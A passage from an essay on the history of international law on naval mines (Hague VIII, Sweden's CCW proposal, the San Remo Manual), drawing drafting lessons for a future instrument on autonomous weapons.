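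The ICRC (1994) supported the idea in its report for the CCW's first review conference. It considered Hague VIII outdated in some respects, particularly because it refers only to contact mines, and recommended that states consider the Swedish draft with a view to adopting a protocol. But it warned them not to accept less protection than they had in 1907. It was most concerned about Article V, which it thought gave very clear guidance on who must clear the mines after a war. That concern was reasonable, because a new protocol might have counted as the new convention that would end Hague VIII under Article XII.

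### Why the draft went nowhere

In October 1989 Lord Trefgarne, a trade minister, told the House of Lords that the government had looked carefully at the draft but considered existing arrangements, notably the 1907 convention (Hague VIII), sufficient (Hansard, 1989). The notes to *Naval mines* quote a similar Soviet view that Hague VIII counted as customary law "for all its weak points".

Britain's answer had some force at the time. The mine that damaged the *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988 was a moored contact mine, the kind that Hague VIII regulates. But Iran had never joined the convention, so the "existing arrangements" could have restrained it only as customary law. Britain also had evidence that contact mines were no longer the only threat, since its own divers had recovered a modern influence mine from the Gulf of Suez in 1984.

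By February 1995 the British position had softened. Nicholas Soames, a defence minister, told the House of Commons that the government was studying the Swedish proposal closely and would decide before the review conference. But Britain's main aim was stronger rules on anti-personnel landmines, and he did not want new protocols to distract from that, according to Hansard (1995). Proposals on blinding weapons, from Sweden and the ICRC, and on small-calibre ammunition, from Switzerland, were also competing for the conference's time.

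Sweden was well placed to press its case. The Swedish diplomat Johan Molander chaired the preparatory talks and then presided over the conference, which opened in Vienna in September 1995. The committee on new protocols finished the laser protocol in five meetings. Its working papers, listed in the CCW Review Conference's *Final Document, Part II* (1996), were all about lasers and blinding weapons. The conference did not finish the landmine protocol until May 1996.

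The delegates postponed the question of naval mines. Their final declaration, reprinted in the CCW Review Conference's *Final Document, Part I* (1996), proposed that the next conference consider "eventual further measures in relation to naval mines". That conference, in 2001, extended the CCW to civil wars and began the work that led to the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. Letts notes in *Naval mines* that Sweden's proposals had little international support and went no further.

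The priorities of 1995 are understandable, since the final declaration estimated that landmines were killing or maiming hundreds of people a week, mostly unarmed civilians. Naval mines were causing no comparable harm. Because they had few recent victims, no campaign was pressing governments to overcome their navies' reluctance, whereas in 1907 the deaths off China had at least put mines on the agenda.

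The 1996 declaration also suggested holding a review conference every five years. The parties have roughly kept to that schedule, most recently in November 2026, but none of the conferences has adopted rules on naval mines. Regular meetings improve on Article XII's single date, but they do not ensure that anyone revises the rules.

### A new treaty, a restatement or a court

The law on mines changed after 1907, even though the treaty did not. While Sweden was looking for support, lawyers and naval officers met every year to write the San Remo Manual. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice had already extended the duty to warn ships.

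| Route | Example for mines | Whom it binds | What it can settle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Sweden's draft | States that join | Exact limits, deadlines and procedures | Reluctant states can stay out or, under consensus, block it |
| Expert restatement | San Remo Manual | Nobody | Detailed rules for every type of weapon | Navies may ignore it |
| Court applying customary law | Nicaragua judgment | The two parties to the case, though the custom binds states generally | Broad duties, such as warning ships | Needs a dispute and consent to the court's jurisdiction |

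The CCW's parties adopted the amended landmine protocol in May 1996, but it entered into force only in December 1998, after 20 states had accepted it. A state that accepted only the 1980 version still has its looser duties. But a treaty can set a figure such as 90% within 30 days, which judges could hardly derive from custom.

Experts can write rules quickly, and no state can veto them, but they have little influence if they go much further than navies will accept. In 1913 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, adopted a manual of naval war that forbade automatic contact mines in the open sea, but a year later Germany and Britain were laying them there. The San Remo Manual kept closer to what navies already did, and some lawyers think its rules on mines are becoming customary law.

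A restatement has the most effect when governments copy it into their own manuals, which guide officers and can serve as evidence of what a state accepts as law. Letts notes that the American and British manuals both repeatedly cite Hague VIII as authority for their rules on mines. Neither government had to ratify anything to do this.

Court rulings depend on which cases happen to arise. The Corfu Channel and Nicaragua judgments came 37 years apart, and each followed an incident in which people had already been hurt. A state can also avoid being bound by a customary rule if it has objected consistently since the rule began to form.

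Hague VIII gave the judges and experts who developed the law a text to build on, even though it never formally applied in any war. The judges in the Nicaragua case drew on it, and the San Remo group started from it. The 2026 elements could serve the same purpose for autonomous weapons even if they never become binding, so their wording matters whatever legal form states choose in 2028.

### Words that age well

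In its 1994 report the ICRC compared four ways to word a rule against blinding weapons, drawing on earlier treaties and military manuals. Hague VIII and the later law on mines offer parallels for three of them:

| What the rule names | ICRC's example for blinding | Parallel for mines |
|---|---|---|
| A type of weapon | Ban some or all lasers meant for use against people or sensors | Article I on drifting contact mines |
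| A use of a weapon | Ban the use of lasers against people | Article II on mining ports to stop trade |
| An effect, whatever the weapon | Ban weapons whose primary effect is to damage eyesight | None in Hague VIII |
| Conduct | "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited" | Duty to warn ships of a known danger |

The third wording would have covered weapons that nobody had invented yet, but the ICRC expected arguments about what counted as a weapon's primary effect. In 1995 states chose a version of the first wording. Their protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, so it would not cover a device that blinded people by some other means.

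Broadly worded rules stay useful longest as weapons change, but governments find them harder to accept because no navy can know which future weapons they will take away. Hague VIII was worded more narrowly. Its one-hour limit on drifting mines would suit magnetic mines as well as contact mines, but the word "contact" excluded them.

In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the law-of-war lawyer Natalie Nunn draws a similar lesson from the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons. The protocol covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have argued ever since about munitions that burn people but are mainly meant for something else, such as making smoke. Nunn recommends rules about what a system may do, whatever its makers call it.

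### An open definition under a consensus rule

Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements describes autonomous weapons by their functions, so it should stay useful for longer than "automatic submarine contact mine" did. Subparagraph (c) also leaves the characterisation open to later change. But someone would have to propose a change, and under the CCW's consensus rule any party could block it.

Because changes require consensus, the first version of the text will be hard to revise. A state that wants to exclude its missile defences from a broad text will need everyone's agreement, as will states that want to close a gap in a narrow one. Delegations therefore have good reason to argue at length over a single word such as "identify".

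The two sides do not have equal chances, however. A government can decide on its own to read a definition narrowly, but it cannot impose a wider one on others. Türkiye, for example, recorded its reading of paragraph 25 on the day the group adopted it.

The most likely gap concerns the human operator. An attack falls outside paragraph 25 if an operator intervenes in it, so an army could give one operator a button that approves a hundred attacks at once and claim that a person had intervened in every one. Controlled mines raised much the same question when an operator left the circuit closed all night.

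Nunn argues that consensus can make the CCW a "regulatory ceiling", because the most reluctant states determine how far a rule goes. The members of a separate treaty could revise it by majority vote, but states that did not join would be free to ignore both the original and the revision.

### Technical annexes and scheduled reviews

The 1996 landmine protocol puts its numerical limits in a technical annex. This keeps the main text readable but does not make the limits easier to change, because the annex is part of the protocol and amending it requires the same agreement as amending the main text. The limits have not changed since 1996.

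Other treaties have quicker procedures. Under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, silence counts as acceptance of most technical amendments, so they do not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve them. They enter into force on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A government that objects in time does not have to apply the change.

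The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because it deals with arms. It bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons, whatever their composition, and lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. The parties can change the lists without amending the treaty. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and in November 2019 the parties added chemicals of that family to the strictest list. The general ban already covered the agent, so the slow update left a gap only in the monitoring.

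An instrument on autonomous weapons could work the same way. The main text would set out the duties, described by function, and an annex would hold the technical details that may need revision, such as failure rates for self-destruct devices or methods for testing software. Negotiators would need consensus once, to adopt the procedure, instead of every time they wanted to change the annex. Governments that resist new obligations would probably also resist a procedure that treats their silence as consent to them. The right to opt out might persuade some of them, but then different armies would follow different limits.

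Scheduled expert reviews would be easier to agree on. The parties to the 1996 landmine protocol already meet every year, and the CCW Review Conference expected those meetings to examine how the protocol was working. For autonomous weapons, a standing panel could report every two years on new types of weapon, failures in use and limits that no longer fit the technology. The panel would not need consensus to publish, and its reports would not be binding, so it would resemble the San Remo group but meet on a schedule.

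To avoid repeating the failure of Article XII, the instrument should specify who calls the review and what happens if nobody does. Negotiators could also make a limit tighten automatically unless the parties agree to keep it. For example, the permitted failure rate might fall from 10% to 5% after five years. A state that wanted to block the change would then have to persuade all the other parties, though many governments might refuse to join on those terms.

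### Precise rules now or general rules that last

Nunn argues that the CCW worked best when states set precise technical limits early, as they did with blinding lasers and with weapons that injure by fragments invisible to X-rays. She says the landmine rules took longer to agree on and were easier to reverse because landmines were already part of military planning. She expects autonomous weapons to be harder to remove than mines, because clearance teams can map and clear a minefield, whereas targeting software spreads through armies and arms markets.

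Armies had little use for either of the weapons that states banned early, so states might have agreed to the same bans later. Her comparison therefore does not show whether acting early made agreement easier. Autonomous weapons are more like landmines, because armies already use and value them.

Timing still mattered for lasers. According to the ICRC, experts who met in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 thought it was too early for specific limits on laser weapons, but most wanted states to watch developments and act before the weapons became widely accepted. States did so about twenty years later. If they had waited until armies had bought the weapons in large numbers, the military objections would have been stronger.

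The first argument for general rules is that Hague VIII's duty to take precautions carried over to newer mines more clearly than its technical limits did. With exact rules, states can also argue that whatever the rules leave out is lawful, as Britain anticipated in its 1907 declaration. General rules are also easier to agree on. Their weakness is that, in war, a commander decides what "every possible precaution" requires.

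Negotiators do not have to make the same choice for every subject. The way a weapon recognises its target changes fastest, so an exact rule about sensors or software written in 2027 could be out of date before it entered into force. The questions of how long a weapon stays dangerous, how large an area it covers and whether anyone announces it have hardly changed since 1907, and they do not depend on what sets the weapon off. States could settle them now in hours and kilometres. The figures would have to differ by type of weapon, since an air-defence battery may need to stay on for weeks and a small attack drone for less than an hour. They therefore belong in an annex that the parties can change.
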